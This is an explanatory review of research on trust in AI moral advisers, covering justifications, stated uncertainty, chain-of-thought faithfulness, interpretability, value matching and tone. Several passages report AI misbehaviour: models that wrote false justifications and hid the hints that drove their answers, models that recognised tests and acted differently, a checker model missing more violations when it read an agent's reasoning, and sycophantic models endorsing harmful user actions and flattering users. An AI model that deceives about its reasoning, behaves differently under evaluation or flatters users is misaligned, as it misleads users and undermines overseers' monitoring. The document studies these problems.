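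One group read the passage from the earlier experiments about a later upgrade and an understanding uncle. Another read a blunt recommendation to sell for more money, padded to about the same length with a restatement of the case. The last group read that laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200, that aliens scan the internet for fair laptop sales, and that fortune-telling squirrels foresee fame for anyone who sells for more.

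| Justification | Change in judgement (100-point scale) | Rating of AdviceAI's trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points towards the advice | Highest |
| None, only filler text | 6.9 points towards the advice | Middle |
| Absurd reasons | 6.9 points away from the advice | Lowest |

Good reasons did not persuade participants significantly more than filler text did. Landes and colleagues conclude that participants deferred to the chatbot, but not blindly. On this account, people accept a recommendation because the chatbot made it, unless something in the text makes them doubt it.

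People's ratings put the three versions of AdviceAI in the same order for quality, trustworthiness and willingness to follow its advice. Reasons can therefore change how much people say they trust an AI without a matching change in its influence. The effect on trustworthiness was medium-sized (η² = .07), but that figure covers all three versions, so the squirrels may account for much of it.

It is uncertain whether good reasons add nothing. Landes and colleagues do not give a separate figure for good reasons, but their averages imply a shift of about 10 points, 3 more than for the bare recommendation. That difference has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect.

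An equal effect would not prove that people were deferring, either. The reason to prefer $300 to $200 is obvious, so the bare recommendation may only have reminded participants of a reason they had already thought of. The filler was also not quite neutral, since it described the uncle's offer as "a financial transaction" and the stranger's as "a new opportunity". A better test would use a dilemma where few people think of the strongest reason on their own.

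The evidence that absurd reasons backfired is clearer, though Landes and colleagues had not predicted this. Participants may have taken the mention of squirrels as a sign that there was no better argument for the stranger's offer. They did not seem aware of how the advice affected them. When asked whether they would have given the same answer regardless of AdviceAI's recommendation, the three groups gave almost identical replies (*p* = .938), although the advice had moved them in opposite directions.

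### Support from the footbridge, and a contrary result

Krügel and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in *Justification optional* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 1,269 participants. Each participant faced the footbridge dilemma and saw a recommendation, either alone or with a short argument. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, others from a human moral adviser. Participants did not accept the advice more readily when it came with an argument, whichever adviser they thought had given it. According to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, an earlier version of the paper, an argument made the advice seem more plausible without making it more influential.

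Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who must choose between killing one person and letting five die may welcome any recommendation because it ends the struggle. This is plausible for the footbridge dilemma but less so for the laptop case, where the choice is hardly agonising. If a bare recommendation works equally well in both cases, relief cannot be the whole explanation.

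By contrast, in the Moscow experiment by Venerina and colleagues, the supposed AI was much more influential when it justified its answers (*d* = 0.80). They think the reasons made the machine seem unbiased and "ethically literate", and they warn of "a deceptive sense of objectivity". Their small experiment deserves less weight than the two larger ones, and the setting may also matter. A robotic voice that gives a verdict without reasons is stranger than a short reply in a chat window, and participants in the experiment by Landes and colleagues had already received useful answers from AdviceAI.

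### When an explanation costs trust

An explanation can also reveal something the user dislikes. Suppose the chatbot tells the seller to keep her promise because her uncle is rich and may remember her in his will. She may agree with the verdict and think less of the adviser. (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies such combinations, using reasons matched to each participant's values.)

In Myers and Everett's harm cases, participants trusted rule-based advisers slightly more than utilitarian ones, even after allowing for whether they agreed with the advice. This is some evidence that giving a utilitarian reason lowers trust. But the utilitarian reason always came with the utilitarian verdict, so participants may have objected to the killing rather than to the argument for it.

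A cleaner experiment would keep the verdict fixed and change only the reason. Every participant would read that the seller should keep her promise, but one group would read that breaking it is dishonest, another that it is unfair to the uncle, and another that family quarrels cause more unhappiness than $100 is worth. Any difference in trust between the groups would then come from the explanation.

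Explaining unpopular advice does not seem to be enough to make people follow it. In Wolff's first study, all the advice came with an explanation, but the utilitarian advice hardly changed people's choices.

An explanation can rightly lower a user's trust in an AI adviser. If she rejects sacrificing one person to save several, and the adviser justifies its verdict by counting lives, she learns that she can expect it to disagree with her again. A designer who hides reasons that users dislike would deprive them of this useful information.

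### When an explanation wins acceptance for a mistake

A plausible explanation can also make a wrong answer harder to notice. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* points out that people do not always recognise good advice. Presumably they also fail to spot some bad advice. For example, a fluent argument for taking the stranger's $300 can still leave out the promise.

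A recent test with an AI as the checker shows how large the effect can be. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of what GPT-6 Astra had done in a security simulation. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning.

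OpenAI did not report how many records the comparison included or why the checker did worse. The two models are also closely related and may miss the same errors, so a human reader might do better. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more explanation always makes errors easier to find.

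### Stating uncertainty

The anthropologist Webb Keane has urged developers to stop chatbots from speaking in "spurious certainties" and to make clear that they give only probabilities. But a probability for a moral verdict is harder to interpret than a probability of rain. It may reflect uncertainty about a fact, such as whether the uncle needs the laptop, or, even when all the facts are known, about how much a promise weighs against $100. A chatbot may also sound certain and then give the opposite answer when someone asks again, as GPT-4o did with the trolley problem.

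Developers can measure how much a model's answers vary by asking it the same question many times, which requires no moral benchmark. A chatbot could then tell the user that it recommends the uncle in six attempts out of ten. This figure would be accurate, but it would measure the model's consistency, not its chance of being right. OpenAI's o1-mini almost always endorsed pulling the lever, but that consistency would not persuade someone who thinks pulling it is wrong.

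For "70% sure" to mean a 70% chance of being right, someone has to choose a benchmark and check that about 70% of the verdicts given with that confidence match it. An adviser that passes this check is calibrated, and its estimates would be very useful. Suppose again that the seller is right 70% of the time and that her errors are independent of the adviser's. If they disagree and a calibrated adviser is 90% sure, she should follow it. If it is only 60% sure, the probability that it is right is

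0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.39,

so she should keep her own view. Without the estimates she would have to treat both pieces of advice alike. The calculation flatters the adviser's usefulness a little, because cases that are hard for it are probably hard for her too.

Researchers don't yet know whether admitting doubt would raise or lower trust. The main experiments on moral advice vary who gives it, what it recommends and whether it includes reasons, but not how sure the adviser claims to be. The closest evidence is the 2016 finding that people distrust a utilitarian less if he found the decision very difficult. Someone can find a decision painful and still be sure of it, so this is not direct evidence about doubt, but it suggests that an adviser may not lose trust by acknowledging that a case is hard.

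If people trust chatbots more when they sound torn, developers have a reason to make them sound that way, whether or not the model's accuracy warrants it. Training can easily change how confident a model sounds. After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model, it hedged much less but was no more accurate, so users could not take its firmer tone as evidence that it was right.

### Published values

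Some developers publish documents, sometimes called constitutions, that set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Users can check these documents to find out whether an AI adviser is meant to serve only their interests or also to consider other people's. Outsiders can also object to a principle before it shapes millions of conversations.

The document is evidence of what the developer wants, but the model may do something else. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether its models fail to follow the Model Spec, and states that no one can test a model in every situation. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, though not necessarily better. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often tried to work out what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the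 tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores are informative, though not exact.

Published values justify more trust when they come with test results, particularly from the kind of case the user has in mind, because a general commitment to honesty doesn't fully determine what a system will advise when someone asks whether to disappoint a relative. Publishing the values might also correct the stereotype that AI is rigidly utilitarian, if they give weight to promises and rights and users read them.

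### Why written reasoning may not show what caused an answer

Many models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before they answer. Some chatbots show users this text or a summary of it. A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, but an unfaithful one can still look like a record of that process.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes this idea precise. Let *P* be the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer by way of the written steps:

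*P* → *C* → *A*.

A model's reasoning steps are *sufficient* if knowing them makes the answer easier to predict, *complete* if they capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and *necessary* if changing them changes the answer. A model that settles on an answer and then writes a justification can produce sufficient steps, because the justification points to the answer. But those steps are not necessary, because the model would have given the same answer without them.

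Suppose the seller mentions that all her friends would take the $300. The chatbot recommends the stranger, and its chain of thought discusses only the price and the uncle's likely reaction. If it would have recommended the uncle without the remark about her friends, then the remark changed the answer without appearing in the written steps, and those steps are incomplete. She can't tell this from the text, which may be sensible.

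In 2025, Anthropic tested whether two models disclosed the shortcuts they used to answer questions, Exame reports. It added hints about the answer to test questions and checked whether a hint that changed a model's answer also appeared in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and left out the hint.

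Those percentages may make the models look worse than they were. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. A chain of thought containing "most people would accept the higher offer" may reflect the remark about the friends without quoting it.

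Another way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to alter it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the written steps and checks whether the rest of the model's answer follows them. If the model ignores the error and reaches its usual answer, the answer did not depend on those steps. How much the answer depends on the steps varies partly with the difficulty of the task, so one faithfulness score cannot describe a model on every task.

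The type of model matters as well. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. That research tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user, on questions from a general-knowledge exam. The user's view is probably a hidden influence on moral advice too, but moral questions often lack the accepted answers that exam questions have. Someone describing a quarrel also gives hints in nearly every sentence, so chatbots could conceal the influence of hints at a quite different rate.

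The reasoning of newer models may be harder to follow. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

How much an unfaithful explanation matters to the seller depends on what she uses it for. If the chatbot writes that she gave her word, she can judge for herself how much that matters to her decision about the laptop, whatever caused the verdict. But she cannot infer that promises will affect its next verdict, so the explanation gives her no reason to trust the chatbot as an adviser.

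### What interpretability can show

Interpretability research tries to avoid this problem by studying what happens inside a model. Access to the model is not enough, according to Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari, whose explanation Financiarul summarises. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, anyone can inspect each step, which is a simple operation such as addition or multiplication. But a single answer takes so many steps that nobody can follow how the model reached it.

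Researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how they found patterns of activity that seemed to stand for single concepts, such as God, but then learned that the "God" pattern could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Different teams also produced different maps of the same model. Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team moved from full reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months.

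Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a snapshot of the original model's activity into a description, and the other reconstructs the snapshot from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the description contains more information about the snapshot. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

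The same tool revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that a model could infer from context. This might be its most valuable use for moral advice. If a chatbot has inferred that the seller is a woman, an auditor would want to know whether its advice calls for more family loyalty from her than from a nephew. A description of the model's activity can't show this, because a model can represent a fact without using it. The auditor would also have to change the seller's gender, keep the rest of the story the same and compare the verdicts.

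The descriptions can also be unfaithful, because training rewards them for carrying information rather than for being true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had to confirm their main findings with other methods.

Researchers also use other tools to look for concepts at intermediate stages of a model's computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a preliminary version that more reliably identifies the concepts a model uses at these stages. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use a related technique to follow how ideas develop inside a model as it writes. They then train a classifier to detect where the written reasoning departs from the computation. A developer could use a similar method to flag moral advice whose stated reasons are probably not the real ones.

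Even a model trained to be honest may be limited in what it can report about itself. A July 2026 paper from Anthropic, listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found that Claude can report on a small set of its internal representations, but that a much larger share of its processing is automatic. If a bias works through the automatic part, asking the chatbot why it sided with the uncle may not reveal the bias.

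For now, interpretability is more useful to developers and auditors than to people who want advice. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The seller cannot look inside the model. She could have better grounds for trust if an independent auditor examined it and published the findings, though she would then be relying on the auditor.

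### Whether opacity itself creates authority

The case for transparency assumes that people trust an adviser more, or at least more wisely, when they can see how it works. Keane and Tewari argue in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) that a chatbot gets part of its authority from people *not* seeing how it works. They compare chatbots to oracles. In the Hindu practice of Ram Shalaka, a person with a question puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting procedure leads from there to a verse of scripture. Because no one can explain how the random choice connects with the answer, the answer seems disinterested and its source seems to lie beyond human limits.

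On this argument, chatbots are similarly inscrutable, even to their designers, and people also bring them questions they can't settle by their own judgement. Ask Delphi, named after the ancient Greek oracle, received three million queries within a few weeks in 2021. Keane had already discussed explicitly religious chatbots in the University of Michigan's *are you there ai its me god* (2023), including some that answer moral questions in the voice of Krishna or Jesus. Keane and Tewari claim that opacity contributes to AI's authority, not that most people think AI is divine.

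Part of the comparison fits the experiments well. Many people see a machine as disinterested, including the participants who mentioned that an AI checking compliance has no ulterior motives. Chatbot answers also depend partly on chance, because developers usually include some randomness in how a model's words are selected. A user who asks once sees only one of the possible verdicts, much as the person at the grid sees only one verse.

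But there are simpler explanations of a chatbot's authority than mystery. Skai's *Οι χειρομάντες και τα chatbots τεχνητής νοημοσύνης έχουν κάτι κοινό*, a Greek essay comparing chatbots with palm readers, attributes the chatbots' apparent wisdom to fluency, confidence and frequent usefulness. In *Justification optional*, people accepted unexplained advice from a human moral adviser as readily as explained advice, so an unexplained verdict can influence people even when it doesn't come from a machine. Myers and Everett's participants were slow to expect further agreement from an AI that had agreed with them once, which is not how people usually treat an oracle.

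The experiments with reasons are a weaker objection to Keane and Tewari's opacity argument than they seem. AdviceAI's trust ratings were highest when it gave good reasons, whereas a simple version of the argument would predict that explanations lower trust. But a reason for keeping a promise does not reveal how a chatbot arrived at its advice, so AdviceAI was just as opaque in Keane and Tewari's sense with reasons as without them. To test their argument, researchers would have to vary what people know about the process while keeping the advice the same. One group might see only the verdict about the laptop, and another might also see that the same chatbot, asked the same question ten times, chose the uncle six times and the stranger four.

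## Matching an adviser's decisions and reasons to the user's values

A user can know exactly how a chatbot reached its advice and still reject the advice because it rests on values she doesn't share. One response is to match the adviser to the user's values. An adviser has *decision alignment* with a user if it recommends the option her values favour, and *reason alignment* if it justifies its recommendation with values she holds.

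Park and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* with a dilemma about a birthday party. Maya has planned her 30th birthday for months and is anxious about it. She has never missed her best friend's big moments, but the friend is now burned out and behind on a presentation for Monday. The friend must decide whether to go to the party or stay at home and prepare. If the friend cares more about people close to her than about personal success, her values favour going. An adviser could reply to her in four ways.

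| | Reasons based on care for Maya | Reasons based on success |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Maya told you she was anxious and needs you beside her | Going shows that you stay composed under pressure |
| Stay at home | You would be too worn out to be warm, and a friendship has to be sustainable | The presentation is a test of your competence |

Advice to go for Maya's sake matches the friend's values in both decision and reasons. Advice to go because composure impresses people matches only her decision, and advice to stay home for the sake of the friendship matches only her reasons.

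### Earlier work on shared values

The idea that people trust those who share their values comes from research on human institutions. Siegrist and colleagues argued that people trust an agency if they feel it shares their goals, values and opinions. Similarly, someone who cares more about cost than beauty will probably trust an architect who has shown the same priority.

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, applied this idea to AI. They used a questionnaire to rank ten values for each of 89 participants, who then imagined rescuing a hostage with help from five software agents. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended armour. Each then added advice that expressed a different pair of the ten values, from the participant's top two down to the bottom two. An agent expressing security and independence, for example, told the participant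 to hand the kidnapper to the police but let them choose their own equipment.

Participants trusted an agent more if they thought its values resembled their own. The rank correlation was 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings, and perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. But the attempt to control similarity failed, because participants thought the agent with their third- and fourth-ranked values was closer to them than the agent with their top two. The result is therefore about *perceived* similarity, which may be an effect of trust as well as a cause. Someone who likes an agent's advice may both trust it and conclude that it shares her values.

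*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) reports a similar pattern among simulated agents, which rated each other as more trustworthy when their assigned values were closer. This may show only that language models have learned how people talk about trust. Information about an AI's values can have the opposite effect on real users. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), some people saw a description of an AI's values before writing with its help, and others saw those values compared with their own. People relied on the AI less, though the effect depended on their background and the writing task.

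The hostage experiment could not show whether people wanted an adviser to share their conclusions or their reasons, because the agents' recommendations changed along with the values they expressed. Park and colleagues varied the adviser's conclusions and reasons separately.

### Three advisers for each person

Park and colleagues first gave 121 people in the US and UK a 21-item questionnaire. Each item described a person with particular priorities, and participants rated on a six-point scale how much that person resembled them. The answers produced a score for each of ten values, including benevolence (care for people close to oneself), universalism (fairness to everyone), achievement and self-direction. Every dilemma set two of these values against each other. The researchers treated the option favoured by the participant's higher-scoring value as that participant's decision.

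Each participant then met three advisers called AdvisorBot Blue, Green and Pink. One matched the participant's decision and reasons, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. The advisers kept these roles through eight dilemmas, which also included whether to leave a career in finance for an art residency and whether to let a boss pay for dinner. After reading the three replies to each dilemma, participants chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

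Next, participants considered six new tasks, such as apologising to a friend or choosing between job candidates. For each, they picked an adviser to consult and an adviser to act on their behalf, or refused all three. They also decided whether to let an adviser draft replies to five friends who wanted advice. This time they did not see what any adviser would say. Their choices are in the table, which leaves refusals out of its last three columns.

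| Choice | Refused all advisers | Shares both | Shares decision only | Shares reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask, after reading replies | Not offered | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Consult on a personal matter | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Consult on a matter affecting others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Draft a reply to a friend | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Act on a personal matter | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
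| Act on a matter affecting others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

When participants chose whom to ask, the adviser that shared only their reasons had a statistically significant lead over each of the others. For the new tasks, the balance shifted 12.9 percentage points from this adviser towards the fully aligned one. Park and colleagues suggest that people who ask for advice may welcome a different perspective because they can still ignore the verdict, whereas people who delegate a task have to care more about what the adviser will decide.

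That is plausible, but participants had no clear favourite in the new tasks. The fully aligned adviser led the one that matched only the user's reasons by 6.0 points, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points either way, and choices about acting split almost evenly. Participants no longer saw replies, so they may have had little basis for choosing.

Participants refused every adviser in 12% of choices about which one to consult, 27% about which one should draft for them and 38% about which one should act for them. The questions about consulting and acting covered the same six tasks, so the rise between them comes from the adviser's role, not the task. Participants with a stronger preference for one value over its rival were somewhat more likely to refuse advisers for consulting and drafting, even though the researchers had built the advisers from those preferences. All the tasks were hypothetical,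 and no adviser sent a message or rejected a candidate. People might delegate more readily when it saves them real work, or less readily when a mistake would lose them a friend.

### Did people want an adviser who disagreed?

Park and colleagues conclude that people may value an alternative to their own decision if the adviser argues for it from their own values. But two of the three advisers recommended the same option, so participants who preferred that option had to divide their choices between them, as voters do when two similar candidates stand. Let *s* be the share of choices in which a participant preferred the option her values favoured, and suppose she then picked at random between the two advisers who recommended it. The fully aligned adviser, the one that shared only the decision and the one that shared only the reasons would receive

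*s*/2, *s*/2 and 1 − *s*.

If *s* is 0.6, these shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, almost exactly what the study found. The results therefore cannot rule out that participants usually wanted the decision their values favoured and ignored the reasons. Of the two advisers that made the same recommendation, the one that gave the participant's own reasons had no reliable advantage (1.9 points, *p* = .54). People who checked the replies beforehand rated the reasons in such pairs as only moderately different, averaging 3.02 out of 5.

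A fourth adviser that shared neither the user's decision nor the user's reasons would have helped settle the question. In the party case, it would have told Maya's friend to stay home because the presentation tests her competence. With two advisers recommending each option, the researchers could have compared the appeal of the reasons on both sides.

The study also inferred participants' decisions from their values instead of asking for them. A woman can value friendship above success and still think she needs to stay at home this weekend. The adviser classed as disagreeing with her would then have recommended what she already wanted to do, for reasons she liked. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire does not capture what people would decide. This limitation may explain why their result seems to conflict with that of Myers and Everett, whose participants judged each dilemma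 themselves and trusted advisers who agreed with them.

The dilemmas were also atypical. Park and colleagues searched 200 everyday dilemmas from *MoReBench* for clear conflicts between opposed values, such as benevolence and achievement, and only 18 passed their checks. Most everyday dilemmas involve values that people readily hold together, such as care for one person and fairness to everyone, and in those it would be harder to tell whose reasons an adviser was using.

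### Advisers that take the user's side

Matching an adviser to its user can easily become sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a broad form that they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when it answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you."

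The researchers tested 11 models on general requests for advice, on Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and on statements about harmful conduct such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. (This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.) The models sided with the posters in 51% of cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

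In one case that The Decoder describes, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that the park had no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". In an example from Stanford (2026), someone had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Neither AI reply states that the user was right, which may be one reason people do not notice the flattery.

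The Reddit figure could reflect either flattery or poor judgement, because all the posters had been judged wrong and every mistake therefore counted as sycophancy. In the previous year's version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with the poster half the time. The general requests are better evidence because they allowed free answers. The models still endorsed the user's action far more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time.

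Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US to find out how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved of the author's conduct or, like the Reddit community, disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

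After the live conversation, users of the approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than users of the critical one, and were 10% less willing to make amends, for instance by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined cases, where approving replies raised people's belief that they were right by as much as 62% and lowered their willingness to make amends by as much as 28%. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

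Participants nevertheless trusted the approving chatbot more. In the live conversations, they rated its competence 8% higher and its moral character 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. These differences are small compared with the change in how people judged themselves. In the experiment with different labels, participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement about as much either way. Other studies have found the same gap between stated trust and influence. Participants were influenced more if they thought the adviser was objective, and many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

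Cheng and colleagues had no neutral adviser for comparison, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The difference in trust may therefore come from approval raising it, criticism lowering it, or both. In the live conversations, the critical chatbot ignored the merits of the case as much as the flattering one did, because it was instructed to find the user's conduct unjustified whatever had happened. Some of those users had presumably done nothing wrong, and for them being more willing to apologise was not an improvement. The imagined cases avoid this problem for anyone who accepts the Reddit community's verdict.

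### Dissent that flatters

Cheng's participants trusted an adviser that approved of them, while Park's most often chose one that argued against the option their values favoured. If vote-splitting produced Park's result, the two findings do not conflict, because most choices in both studies favoured agreement. Even if Park's participants did prefer the dissenting adviser, the findings could still be compatible.

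The dissenting adviser's recommendations depended on the participant's values, and 88% of Park and colleagues' participants put care for others above achievement and power. In the four dilemmas about these values, the adviser therefore usually told caring people to put themselves first, and gave caring reasons for it. For example, it told them to miss Maya's party because they would be too worn out to be good company. It told them to charge a friend for playing the piano at her charity event because hidden resentment would damage the friendship, and to take a well-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because they could press for better conduct from inside. Participants preferred this adviser more strongly in these dilemmas than in the other four.

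Much like GPT-4o's praise for the person who left rubbish on a tree, such advice lets people do what suits them and still think of themselves as considerate. When participants explained in their own words why they had chosen their overall favourite adviser, those who had picked the dissenting one most often wrote that it matched their own views (10 explanations). Only five called it balanced or fair. These numbers are small, but they do not suggest that most of these people wanted to be challenged.

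The kind of disagreement also differed. Maya's friend has not decided yet, so advice to stay at home doesn't criticize her. People who received Cheng's critical replies read that something they had already done, or imagined having done, was wrong. People may accept a lot of disagreement about what to do next if the adviser still treats them as good people, but much less about whether they have behaved badly.

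Researchers could test this with dilemmas in which the dissenting adviser appeals to the user's values to argue that she should make a sacrifice, instead of excusing her from one. People should like this adviser less than one that excuses them if they want permission to avoid the sacrifice, but just as much if they want a fresh perspective.

### How often Claude mirrors its users

People reveal many of their values when they ask for help, so an adviser can match those values without a questionnaire. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude responds to users' values in 308,210 conversations on subjective matters from one week in February 2025. A Claude model labelled the values that each side expressed. The researchers call it mirroring when both sides express the same value, as when a user asks for authenticity and Claude also appeals to it.

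Claude mirrored a value in 20.1% of the conversations in which it supported the user's values, and in 15.3% of those in which it redirected the user towards another perspective. It did so in only 1.2% of those in which it strongly resisted the user's values, for instance because someone wanted help breaking rules.

Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring a user's values is good responsiveness or sycophancy. A mirrored value is a shared reason, which does not by itself determine the decision. If the laptop seller writes that loyalty to her family matters to her, Claude can appeal to loyalty and still tell her something unwelcome about the stranger's $300. The conversations in which Claude mirrored a value while redirecting the user come closest to Park's adviser that shared only the user's reasons. To detect sycophancy, researchers would need to change the user's apparent wishes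 while keeping the facts the same, and see whether the recommendation changed.

Anthropic has since looked for sycophancy more directly in requests for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when a user challenged it, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophantic behaviour, but the share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. On these subjects, the user is often the only source of information and no accepted answer exists. The rates cannot be compared with Cheng's, which count any endorsement of the user's action.

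Developers can reduce sycophancy. After further training on personal guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. But developers still have a commercial incentive to make models that flatter users. In a letter to *Science* that Simanaitis (2026) quotes, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on signals from users. Cheng and colleagues also doubt that the market will correct it, since people prefer models that flatter them, and propose that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release.

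### A personal adviser or an impartial one

None of this rules out matching advisers to their users' values. Reasonable people disagree about how much friendship, success or independence matters, and a single adviser for everyone would press one view on millions of people. A user can also best weigh reasons she already accepts, so those reasons may help her act on her own judgement instead of deferring to the adviser. Matching her values is different from sycophancy, which starts from the result she would like. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would apply her principles even when she disliked the result.

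A capable model, however, can present almost any recommendation as what the user's own values require. For every dilemma in Park and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 wrote an argument from each value for each option, and readers recognised the intended value in 88% of the arguments for the option that the value would not normally favour. Reason alignment makes bad advice more acceptable as easily as it does good advice, so it is poor evidence that an adviser deserves trust.

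A different weakness of decision alignment is that it cannot make the user's decisions more accurate, because an adviser that always reaches her verdict is right exactly as often as she is. This is the same limit on accuracy and agreement, applied to one person instead of the public. An adviser that works from her general values can be more accurate than she is, provided that it doesn't interpret them to favour the answer she wants.

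The most serious objection to a personal adviser is that its advice also affects other people. The laptop seller's uncle has not agreed to let her values settle what she owes him, and an adviser fitted to his values may support a claim that conflicts with hers. Flattery makes this worse. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. An impartial adviser would ask what the promise means to the uncle, whether he or the seller was seeking advice.

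How far an adviser may side with the user depends partly on its role. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to Meng's letter, Cheng and colleagues explain that they compared models with people who had no stake in the conflict because users often regard AI as a neutral outsider. They add that people expect different amounts of agreement and correction from an adviser, someone giving an outside opinion, an editor and an assistant. Close friends may also judge differently from strangers because friends have a relationship and a reputation to protect, but nobody yet knows whether they would side with the user more or less than a chatbot does.

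The case for matching advice to the user's values is strongest when the consequences fall mainly on the user. A single person with savings who is considering an art residency can reasonably want an adviser that gives her love of independence as much weight as she does. In a quarrel, her values are still relevant to what she is willing to give up, but they can't determine what the other person is owed. An adviser could explain its view in her terms while giving her the same account of the facts and of both people's claims that it would give the other person.

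Testers could check this without deciding who is right. They would present the quarrel from the seller's side and then from the uncle's, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did with other conflicts, but would also state each person's values. The adviser could give the two people different reasons, but it should not tell each of them that the other ought to give way. If it does, it is acting as an advocate. Advocates are useful, but someone who hires a lawyer knows which side the lawyer is on, whereas many of Cheng's participants thought their chatbot was objective.

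## How tone, role, user control and first-hand experience change trust

A developer can change how an adviser talks, whether it has a face, what job it does and what the user can adjust without changing its verdicts or reasons. These features may affect trust without improving the advice. If a friendlier tone makes the laptop seller trust a chatbot more while the quality of its advice stays the same, the extra trust is unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' definition.

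### Tone

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested how a chatbot's manner affects people's view of it as a moral adviser. Their 447 participants in China were mostly young, urban and well educated. Each first spent about six minutes talking to a chatbot about stress. One version was warm, with expressions of care and emojis, and the other was formal and efficient.

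Participants then read a dilemma that put lives at stake in some versions and risked only non-fatal harm in others. The chatbot gave a pre-written answer in which it either accepted a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refused to cause any harm. Participants rated how trustworthy the chatbot was, how capable it seemed of deliberate moral choices ("moral agency"), and how capable it seemed of concern for others ("moral emotion").

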